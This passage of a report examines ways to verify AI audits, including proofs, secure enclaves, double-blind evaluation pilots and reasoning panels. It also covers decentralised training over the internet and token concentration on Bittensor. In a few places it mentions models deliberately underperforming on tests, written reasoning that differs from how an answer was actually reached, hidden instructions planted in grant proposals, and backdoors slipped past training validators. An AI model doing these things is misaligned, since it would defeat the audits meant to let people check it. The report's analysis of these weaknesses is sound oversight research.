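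Valid proofs show that the committed data produced the committed weights and that the audit program gave the stated answer, but not that the data were genuine. A social network accused of suppressing posts could delete the embarrassing ones before committing to its database, and every later proof would still be valid. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some developers keep secret.

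### Running the test inside protected hardware

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) can handle larger models at a much lower cost. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a procedure in which an auditor and a developer each check a TEE's attestation. The auditor then sends the TEE the test program and questions, and the developer sends it the weights, all encrypted. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps either side's code from interfering with the rest of the system, and releases only an overall result. It also signs a statement linking this result to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log.

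After the audit, when a user sends a question, another TEE loads the model, compares its hash with the one in the log, and signs the answer together with the audit result. The user can therefore check that the answer came from the audited model.

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time worked only with ordinary processors. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. At the measured speed, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, compared with about 8 minutes and $0.12 on an unprotected graphics processor. That makes the enclave about 48 times as expensive. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 21.7, because it compares the graphics processor with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.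 Most of the overhead came from the lack of a graphics processor. Protected graphics processors avoid most of it, so cost is no longer a strong objection to such audits for models that fit on one server.

The design lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement proving that the first was made from the second. The statement doesn't prove that the two behave alike. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed one, though the two ran with different context sizes. A cautious user would therefore accept the audit only for the version tested.

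*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts the same approach to funding applications, so that a rejected applicant or an appeals board could check which model assessed a proposal. Because applicants write the model's input, the system also has to guard against proposals that contain hidden instructions to the model.

### From stand-ins to a commercial model

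Organisations have to agree on a test before any enclave can run it. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues measured how long agreement took in a 2024 pilot. The pilot involved Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and OpenMined, a nonprofit whose PySyft software lets organisations approve computations on data they don't share. The pilot used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets.

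A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and data, and both sides then read and approved the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud ran it and sent the result to the researcher. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, but transfer and computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. At that pace, an auditor who wanted 20 follow-up tests, each with its own approval, would need more than nine hours. Lawyers and security staff would probably take much longer to approve code that had access to real secrets.

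OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot did not protect anything confidential. Two pilots in 2026 did protect confidential material. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial model with secret weights. AVERI, an institute that researches AI audits, used reserve questions from the AILuminate benchmark, which no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret questions about content that is harmful in Singapore.

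These pilots had to deal with secret code as well as secret weights. If neither side can read the other's program, either program could contain a line that copies the other side's files to the internet. PySyft's solution uses the fact that even a secret program is built from simple public operations, such as multiplying two matrices. A developer can black out parts of its code if the enclave guarantees that those parts call only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the evaluation questions through the network, even without knowing what the code does.

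Google could not rewrite all its software to fit the list, so AVERI accepted some proprietary code that outsiders could not inspect. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys.

Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave's guarantees fail only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together against the user. But in these pilots the evaluators wanted to keep their questions from Google, which also ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and checked the attestation. Google's staff could physically reach the server, and recent attacks on protected memory require that kind of access. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, and it had little to gain by looking in a publicised trial, but using an independent cloud company would have made the evidence stronger.

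Trask and colleagues, who all work for organisations that took part, do not report the running time or the cost. They also leave out the test scores, so readers cannot learn from the paper how safe the model is. The paper does show that a large developer and outside evaluators were willing to entrust real secrets to an enclave.

### A panel that checks the reasoning

A benchmark usually judges a model by its final answers. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose that a decentralised panel should examine the written reasoning behind those answers. In their example, a doctor needs to score the stroke risk of a 58-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat. He gets one point for high blood pressure and one for diabetes, so the correct score is 2. One model follows the rules and gets 2. Another also gets 2, but it confuses the man's age with other numbers and infers high blood pressure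 from a kidney test, although his notes mention the condition directly. A test of final answers would pass both models, but the second could give the wrong score to a patient whose kidney test is normal.

TRUST divides a model's reasoning into segments at five levels of detail and distributes them among auditors. Simple programs check calculations, language models judge other steps, and human experts can take part. Each auditor sees only some segments, so that no one can copy the developer's model from its reasoning. The auditors put up stakes and commit to their votes before revealing them, and a blockchain records the outcome.

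Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 72.4% across several models and benchmarks, which is 4–18% better than the methods they compared it with. More than a quarter of the results were therefore wrong, a high error rate for an audit of medical advice. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the panel reaches correct results with up to 30% dishonest participants, and they report that it withstood 20% in experiments.

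How much a panel improves on one auditor depends on how independent its members are. If five auditors are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, a majority of them is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. Language models used as judges are prone to making the same mistakes because they share known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. Adding more of them would do little to correct such a bias. Weighting votes by stake gives more influence to wealthier auditors, who are not necessarily more careful.

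A panel also judges only what the model wrote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning may not match what happened inside the model, so the model may give a sound explanation for an answer it reached in another way. The auditors also need evidence that the deployed model produced the reasoning, and a TEE could supply that evidence.

### The model in use and the models outsiders never see

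The 2026 pilots tested a copy of Gemini in an enclave that the participants shut down afterwards. The procedure does not link that copy to the one that answers Google's customers. Schnabl and colleagues' design provides this link for models that run in a TEE. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, describes current protected hardware as generally unsuitable for running the largest models at scale. The weights of these models can take up several terabytes.

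Proofs of inference could provide the link instead. If the enclave that ran the audit published the same kind of commitment to the weights that Anthropic's FlashProve prototype uses, a customer could check that the audited weights had produced a particular answer. The audit would have to use the whole-number version of the model, because that is the version whose inference FlashProve proves. An audit of the weights alone would still not cover changes in behaviour that a developer makes by altering the service's standing instructions, its filters or the tools the model can use.

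Outsiders cannot ask to test internal models that they do not know exist, and access to announced models often depends on goodwill. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An enclave removes one reason to refuse, the fear of losing the weights, but a company may have other reasons and does not have to give them.

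Attested results would still improve voluntary testing. The public now usually has to rely on what the developer or the evaluator chooses to say. A signed statement would let anyone check which test was run on which version, and with what result. This would be especially useful when evaluators work inside the company. Trask and colleagues note that such insiders tend to get the deepest access, which outsiders rarely get, but their position gives the public more reason to question their independence. With a signed record, people would not have to take the insiders' word for the scores, although they would still depend on the insiders' judgement about what to test.

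### Agreeing on what to test

An enclave runs a test as written, even if the test is a poor one. In the AILuminate pilot, working groups at MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, had defined the hazards and what counted as a violation. Singapore's institute brought its own questions because harmful content differs from place to place. Both tests concerned what the model says to users, so they would reveal little about whether it could help its developer gain an unfair advantage over competitors or a government.

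Attestation also does not stop a developer from testing many versions and publishing only the best result. If the enclave automatically sent every result to a public log, outsiders would see all the results from the enclave, but not those from tests the developer had run elsewhere first. Schnabl and colleagues point out that some models can deliberately underperform on tests. A model that did so in an enclave would still receive a valid certificate for a misleading score.

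Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them, but it also makes the test's quality harder to judge, because outside experts cannot check the questions for mistakes. Evaluators could publish a sample, reveal old questions after retiring them, or let a second institute inspect the questions. NIST, the American standards agency, plans to run evaluations with OpenMined's software and use what it learns to develop voluntary standards.

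### Checks between rival states

Governments may one day want similar evidence from one another. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that OpenAI has said a coordinated slowdown at "critical junctures" could give researchers time to solve safety problems, and that leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they would prefer to slow down collectively. Few governments would agree to limit their training without a way to check that rivals were doing the same.

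This is much harder than auditing a company's model. A state controls its data centres and can spend heavily on attacking the chips in them, so its rival has little reason to trust attestations those chips sign. Workshop participants therefore discussed combining several methods, most of them at an early stage.

| Method | What it could show | State in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chips | Which software a machine runs | Available, but weak against a state that controls the building |
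| Repeating a sample of logged work | That the logged inputs produced the logged outputs | A prototype that copes with rounding and similar differences |
| Sensors for power use | Roughly what kind of work the chips are doing | First measurements |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | How much computation a training run used | Under discussion among researchers |
| Memory challenges | That a machine has no room for undeclared work | A proposal |

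The methods could make up for one another's weaknesses. Repeating logged work would catch a false entry but miss anything the data centre had kept out of the log. A power sensor might reveal the omission. If the logged work accounted for only half of the electricity used, inspectors would have reason to ask about the rest. The sensor's readings are crude, but this makes them more acceptable to a government that wants to hide its commercial and military secrets.

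Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the memory challenges. A verifier could fill a machine's memory with random data and then ask for the values at randomly chosen positions, allowing too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. An operator that had kept 1% of the memory for something else would have about a 1 in 150 chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of answering 500 such questions correctly. The verifier would not need to read any of the operator's files. But it can challenge only the machines it knows about, so a state could pass every check and still train a model in an undeclared data centre.

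## Training large models over the internet: results so far

Proofs, protected hardware and audits would all work on a model that one company trained in its own data centres. Several start-ups want to train large models on computers that belong to many owners in different countries instead. Their main technical problem is that ordinary internet connections are slow.

Engineers usually divide training among computers by data parallelism. Each computer holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It then calculates a gradient, which lists how much each weight should change to reduce the error. The computers average their gradients, make the same change to their copies, and start on the next batch. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so each exchange is as large as the model.

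Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), an analysis by a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, works this out for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. With 32 bits per number, data travelling both ways, and a home connection of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s), one exchange takes

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 / (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds

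or about eight days. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) in batches of 63 million requires 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years. The fastest data-centre links, at 3.2 million Mb/s, could complete each exchange in 13 seconds.

### Sending less data, less often

The most important remedy is to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, every computer starts from the same weights θ and trains alone for many steps, which brings it to its own weights θᵢ. The *k* computers then average how far they have moved:

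Δ = (1/*k*) Σᵢ (θ − θᵢ)

The computers treat Δ, the average change in their weights, as a gradient and all take one large step with it. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and three computers move it to 0.90, 0.94 and 0.98. The average change is a decrease of 0.06, so in the simplest version all three continue from 0.94. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from previous rounds. According to Epoch AI, computers can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which reduces traffic by a factor of up to 500.

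Quantisation makes each exchange smaller by rounding the numbers. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) describe how Prime Intellect used 8 bits per number instead of 32. Their software divides the usual range of changes into 256 intervals and sends only the number of the interval each change falls in. It still adds up the changes at full precision so rounding errors do not accumulate in the sums.

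Sparsification goes further and sends only the largest changes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo, which divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending 32 bits per weight.

Simply discarding the small changes would harm the model, because many of them add up over time. Each computer therefore keeps a running total *e* of what it has not yet sent, a technique called error feedback:

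sent = Q(top(β*e* + Δᵢ))

new *e* = β*e* + Δᵢ − sent

Here Δᵢ is the computer's own change, "top" selects the 64 largest entries, Q rounds them to 2 bits, and β = 0.95 makes old leftovers fade slowly. Suppose a weight should change by 0.01 in every round, but only entries above 0.05 are among the 64 largest. Its accumulated change passes 0.05 in the sixth round, and the computer then sends it.

The table shows these methods applied to a model with 10 billion weights. In the first three rows, the computers pass their data around a ring, so each one uploads about twice the size of the model.

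| Method | Upload per exchange | Time at 60 Mb/s | Steps between exchanges | Upload time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism, 32 bits | 80 GB | 3 hours | 1 | 3 hours |
| DiLoCo, 32 bits | 80 GB | 3 hours | 100 | 1.8 minutes |
| DiLoCo, 8 bits | 20 GB | 44 minutes | 100 | 27 seconds |
| SparseLoCo | 0.27 GB | 36 seconds | 30 | 1.2 seconds |

The servers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, took about 23 seconds to compute one step. With DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers, 60 Mb/s connections would have left them idle more than half the time. SparseLoCo almost removes the upload delay, but each participant must also download what all the others send. With 20 participants, that is 5.2 GB, which takes nearly 12 minutes at 60 Mb/s and 83 seconds at 500 Mb/s. This download grows with each new participant, while the traffic in a ring hardly changes.

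### Splitting the model between computers

All of these methods still require every participant to have a machine that can hold the whole model. Pluralis Research, another start-up, instead gives each participant a few consecutive layers. Each machine passes its activations to the next, and the corrections travel back in reverse order. Epoch AI points out that this suits large models. If the layers become twice as wide, the machines exchange twice as much data but do four times as much computing, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

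*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B in this way. Each of the model's layers passes on 5,120 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 336 megabits, which take 1.7 seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. A typical machine needs less than 0.3 seconds to compute its layers, so Pluralis designed the layers so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120. Sending these takes 17 milliseconds, plus the delay of the connection.

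Several machines hold copies of the same layers and train them on different texts, so they have to keep the copies similar. Every 20 steps, they average 5% of the weights across the copies while training continues, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

### Letting volunteers write the answers

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, is easier to spread over the internet. The model writes many answers to a mathematics or programming problem, a program marks them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers, and the machines that do this only have to download the current weights and send back text.

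*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this division of labour to further train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model. Volunteers' machines generated the answers, and a trusted central cluster updated the weights. Sending each new 62 GB version of the model to the volunteers took 14 minutes on average. Their machines kept generating answers in the meantime, using weights that were at least two steps old. In preliminary tests on a small model, delays of up to four steps did not slow learning. Epoch AI counts more than 800 volunteer machines, which did four times as much computing as the central cluster.

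To catch volunteers who substitute a smaller model, the software records a fingerprint of the activations every 32 tokens, which slows text generation by about 1%. A validator can check the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the volunteer generated the text. The system also assigns the problems, so that volunteers cannot choose easy ones, and rejects answers that stop at an implausible point. Volunteers who fail a check lose their deposit and place in the network. These safeguards depend on validators that Prime Intellect trusts, so they protect the developer from the volunteers but do not protect the volunteers from the developer.

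### The runs so far

The table covers the main training runs. Where the developers did not publish the amount of computation, the figure is an estimate based on the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token.

| Model | Date | Weights | Training text | FLOP | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | October–November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100 processors each |
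| INTELLECT-2 | Published May 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | Over 800 for writing answers, plus a central cluster |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 17 on average, with at least 8 B200 processors each |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis |

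The start-up Nous Research developed Consilience, and Covenant AI developed Covenant-72B. Epoch AI also mentions two earlier Pluralis models of about 8 billion weights. Prime Intellect trained its later model INTELLECT-3 centrally, so it is not evidence that large models can be trained over the internet.

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on servers from 30 contributors on three continents. Each server trained alone for 38 minutes at a time and then exchanged results with the others. An exchange typically took 103 seconds when all the servers were in the United States, which left 96% of the time for computing, and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world, which left 83%. When 4 of 12 servers dropped out at once, Prime Intellect had to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

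Covenant-72B was more than seven times as large, but Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. This is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because at their compression rate each participant has to upload about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds at the stated limit of 110 Mb/s. Either the connections were faster or part of the transfer happened during computing. Even if the exchanges had taken five minutes, the servers would still have spent 80% of the time computing.

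Pluralis-8B had the least reliable machines. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, including repeat joins and departures. When a large group left at once about two thirds of the way through, the model's error rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Pluralis's own machines helped absorb such losses because they held a copy of every layer.

### How good the models are

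Lidin and colleagues gave several models the same tests without showing them worked examples first. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday situation. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Training | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
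|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Central | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65 billion weights) | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

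Covenant-72B is the best evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model. It roughly matches K2, which took slightly more computation to train. But LLaMA-2, also used for comparison, dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting training data. Covenant AI used a carefully filtered collection of web text and finished with a mixture that included mathematics, code and instructions. Better data could therefore have offset some loss of quality from the compressed exchanges. Covenant's chat version solved 64% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79% for K2's, but did better on harder mathematics and on following instructions.

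Consilience scored no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers, even though its training used almost five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1's. The scores come from a competitor and are for the model from Nous Research's first run, but all the models were given the same tests. The size of a training run is therefore a poor guide to the model's quality.

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues compared INTELLECT-1 with models trained on the same amount of text. On MMLU with worked examples, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5%, between LLaMA-7B (35.1%) and LLaMA-13B (46.9%). On HellaSwag it was about six points behind LLaMA-7B. Epoch AI puts its overall ability close to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took about as much computation to train and was released at around the same time.

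These comparisons do not separate the effects of data, design and distance. Avraham and colleagues separated them better by training the same compressed design on a reliable central cluster for almost half as many steps. The central run's error was slightly lower throughout, so unreliable machines and connections did only a little harm. Both runs used compression, so the comparison does not measure any harm from it. In a smaller test with one billion weights, the compressed design learned as fast as a central run over about 10,000 steps.

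### What it costs

Supporters often suggest that spare computers could train models more cheaply than data centres can. Allen and colleagues find that the industry has mostly shown decentralised training to be feasible, and they call for more rigorous and direct comparisons of its cost.

Pluralis's measurement of efficiency is the nearest thing to a cost comparison. For each unit of nominal computing capacity, its network processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100 processors training a model of similar size. The network therefore needed about 1.6 times as much capacity to match the cluster's speed, and would be cheaper only if each unit of capacity cost less than 63% of what it cost in the cluster. Avraham and colleagues compared capacity rather than cost, and their ratio leaves out storage, staff and the 745 helper programs that supplied the text.

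Machines in a data centre also leave capacity unused. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of decentralised training, reports that Meta used 38–43% of its processors' theoretical capacity when training Llama 3. Training INTELLECT-1 used 36% with servers around the world and 41% with servers only in the United States. Distance therefore need not waste much computing time if the servers and connections are good.

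Admitting strangers also means that some work goes unused. In an average round of the Covenant-72B run, 24.4 participants submitted work and the network used the contributions of 16.9, so participants submitted 44% more work than went into the model. Some of this surplus was deliberate, because the network kept participants in reserve to replace any who dropped out.

Long (2024), writing for Pluralis, argues in *Decentralized Training Looms* that decentralised training can cost less. He says scattered machines do not need a data centre's cooling, which he puts at about 40% of its operating expenses, and can use cheap surplus electricity or serve other purposes at the same time. He gives no measurements of the total cost and concedes that many small devices may need more electricity per calculation. He thinks cost matters less than size, because a network with more computing power than any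 company has could train the best model even if it were inefficient.

Efficiency is likely to fall as networks grow. According to Epoch AI, going from one computer to eight with DiLoCo harms the model as much as cutting its computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase does the same, a network of 10,000 computers needs

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

times as much computation as a single cluster. Nobody has tested this at anything like that scale, since Covenant-72B combined at most 20 contributions per round. Pluralis has already met a version of the problem, however. Its last group of layers slowed down the whole run, but Avraham and colleagues did not add more machines there, because they expected the additional copies to drift apart and slow learning by more than they would speed up computing. Messages for coordinating the machines also took about ten times as long once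 outsiders had joined.

### Whether these networks can catch up

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest central ones, such as the run for xAI's Grok 4. It estimated that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and central ones recently about fivefold. If both trends continue, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes after

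ln(gap) / ln(20/5)

years. A gap of 1,000 gives five years, and Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half. The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If decentralised runs grew tenfold a year, catching up would take ten years, and if they grew fivefold, they would never catch up. The calculation also treats all computation as equally useful. If a large network needed six times as much for the same result, this would add another 1.3 years.

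The 2026 training runs support the technical half of Epoch AI's forecast. Epoch AI predicted that stronger compression would allow a model about eight times as large as INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B, which was already in training when the forecast was made, is 7.2 times as large.

These runs do not support continued 20-fold annual growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, and its developers published it 16 months after INTELLECT-1 was finished. That is less than fivefold growth a year, about the same as for centralised training. At 20-fold growth, it would have used more than 50 times as much. Covenant-72B also used only about 1.6 times as much computation as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B used half as much as INTELLECT-1. A few runs cannot establish a new trend, and a single large one could change this estimate. But Epoch AI's rate includes the years when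 these projects were tiny, and growing 20-fold is much easier from a small base.

Epoch AI also concludes that decentralised training runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold, based on the size of two existing networks. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project so far, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt. Such a data centre could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

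That is far too little room for decentralised networks to catch up on the projected date. After five and a half years of 20-fold annual growth, their runs would be about 14 million times as large as now. Central runs would by then use roughly 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 1,000 times what a network with Bitcoin's budget could manage today. Better chips would narrow this difference, but they would also help the central developers. Epoch AI itself thinks decentralised networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It expects their rapid growth to last another three to six years, but at 20-fold a year they would run out of room to grow in one to three.

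The comparison with Bitcoin is optimistic in other ways too. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train models, so a training network would have to attract different equipment. Bitcoin also pays its miners automatically for results that anyone can check almost instantly, whereas a training network has to put effort into judging whether a contribution is any good.

Long made the same comparison in 2024. Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power needed for the 350,000 H100 processors Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Companies have grown quickly since then, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes plans for single sites of more than a gigawatt and forecasts that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

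There is plenty of computing power outside the largest sites. Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI processors at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre holds less than 2% of it. But the owners of these processors mostly bought them for their own use, so a network would have to offer them something better.

### What is decentralised in each run

The methods for training over long distances are just as useful to a single company. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. The hardware would be spread over much of the eastern United States, but one company would still make every decision. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* calls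 this organisational decentralisation and distinguishes it from community-driven decentralisation, for which it gives INTELLECT-1 as an example.

The community-driven runs also differ in how much they share.

| Model | Who could contribute | How the network dealt with bad contributions | What stayed central |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved providers | Approval in advance; removal of servers that stopped responding | Admission |
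| INTELLECT-2 | Anyone with suitable hardware, for writing answers | Spot checks, with loss of deposit and expulsion | Updating the weights, validation and coordination |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with a server of at least 8 B200s | Tests of whether a contribution improved the model | Scoring by a validator; online storage from one company |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone who met the requirements, up to about 60 machines at a time | Software check on entry; removal after two failed exchanges in three rounds | Admission, the first and last layers, averaging and saved copies |

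Consilience, like INTELLECT-1, admitted only approved participants.

Covenant-72B had the most open admission of any run that trained a model from scratch. Participants registered on the blockchain network Bittensor, which Covenant AI has since broken with. In each round, a validator checked whether some of the contributions reduced the model's error on a small amount of text. If a contribution helped more with other text than with the text assigned to the participant, the participant had probably copied someone else's work and received a negative score. The network also scaled down unusually large contributions so that none could dominate the average. These tests catch useless work and crude sabotage, but a contribution that improved the model on ordinary text while also planting a backdoor could still pass.

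The equipment needed for a run limits who can join it. Few individuals own a server with eight B200s, which is data-centre equipment. Pluralis restricted its run to consumer and workstation graphics cards and one comparable data-centre card. Even so, the typical contributor's machine had 504 GB of working memory, many times what a home computer has, which suggests that many contributors used professional or rented servers. Of the 612 clients that tried to join, 208 got in, and most of those waited hours.

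Pluralis also closely controlled its run. A central service admitted each machine, assigned its layers and issued a short-lived pass, so Pluralis could exclude a participant by not renewing the pass. Its staff could change the entry requirements during training. Pluralis alone ran the first and last layers, which accounted for 30% of the network's computing capacity, and it supplied four machines for each of the five groups of layers in between. Together, its machines held every layer, and its services stored copies of the model during training. Avraham and colleagues' statement that no single party ever possesses the full weights is therefore true only of the outside contributors.

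In all of these runs, the developer chose the model's design and training data. Developers also made changes during training. Prime Intellect altered its mixture of texts when INTELLECT-1 was 80% complete. Covenant AI held one learning rate (the size of the training steps) constant for 13,500 steps because fewer people took part than it expected, and later reduced another when progress slowed. These were sensible engineering decisions, but they were the developer's to make, and contributors who disagreed could withdraw their machines.

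Anyone who dislikes a developer's choices can also start another run, since Prime Intellect and Pluralis have published their training software. A new project would still have to attract its own contributors, and most people may care more about the finished model than the software. Prime Intellect and Covenant AI released their models as open weights, but Pluralis wants, in the long term, to train models whose weights nobody can extract from the network, so that contributors can earn money when the models are used. Whoever governs such a network would decide who can use the model and on what terms.

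## Who controls blockchain networks for AI in practice

Covenant AI recruited the contributors to its 72-billion-weight model through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for AI work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes the network as the largest decentralised AI project by market value. Its public ledger lets outsiders see who holds the tokens and who earns them. In April 2026, a month after completing the model, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused one of the network's founders of controlling it.

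### How Bittensor turns scores into money

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as training language models or generating images. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 subnets in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. Miners do the work, and validators test and score it. Unlike validators on most blockchains, these validators do not maintain the blockchain itself. The subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring method. All of this happens outside the blockchain, which receives only the scores.

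CVJ.CH, a Swiss cryptocurrency news site, reports that the network issues 3,600 new units of its token, TAO, every day. At the March 2026 price of about $345, these are worth $1.2 million. For years, miners and validators each received 41% of a subnet's share and the owner received 18%. According to Bittensor's *Releases*, owners have been able to choose the split within limits since October 2026, and can take up to 33% for themselves.

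A procedure called Yuma Consensus turns the validators' scores into pay. Suppose validator *i* has a share Sᵢ of the stake and gives miner *j* the score Wᵢⱼ. The procedure first finds the benchmark Cⱼ, the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. It cuts any higher score down to this benchmark and adds up the results, weighted by stake:

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ × min(Wᵢⱼ, Cⱼ)

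Each miner's share of the pay is its Rⱼ divided by the total for all miners. In the following example, validator C favours miner 1, perhaps because it secretly owns that miner.

| Validator | Share of stake | Score for miner 1 | Score for miner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 25% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The benchmark is 0.5 for both miners, so C's score of 0.9 counts as 0.5. Miner 1 gets 0.46 points and 53% of the pay, and miner 2 gets 0.40 points and 47%. If C instead holds 51% of the stake, with A at 25% and B at 24%, then C alone sets the benchmarks at 0.9 and 0.1, and miner 1 receives 87% of the pay. The procedure therefore limits the influence of a biased minority but lets a majority holder largely decide how the pay is divided.

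Validators earn more if they have more stake and their scores agree with the stake-weighted majority. A validator who marks down a popular miner for cheating loses part of the income attached to that miner, unless other validators come to agree. Validators can also be tempted to copy each other's scores instead of testing anything. CVJ.CH reports that since July 2024 the network has kept scores encrypted until a later date to prevent this.

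Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how much each subnet received. Since then, each subnet has had its own token, which people trade against TAO. A subnet's income now depends largely on demand for its token. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes a change in July 2026 that tied this income to the token's average price over time. Investors can therefore raise or lower the pay for a subnet's AI work by buying or selling its token.

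### How concentrated the stake is

Lui and Sun collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 Bittensor subnets then active, from March 2023 to the day before the February 2025 change. Both work for FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI network, so they have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. However, their data come from the public ledger.

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone holds the same amount, to nearly 1, when one wallet holds everything. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all the shares, so large holders count heavily. The table shows figures for the median subnet.

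| Measure | Stake | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the richest 1% of wallets | 90% | 24% |
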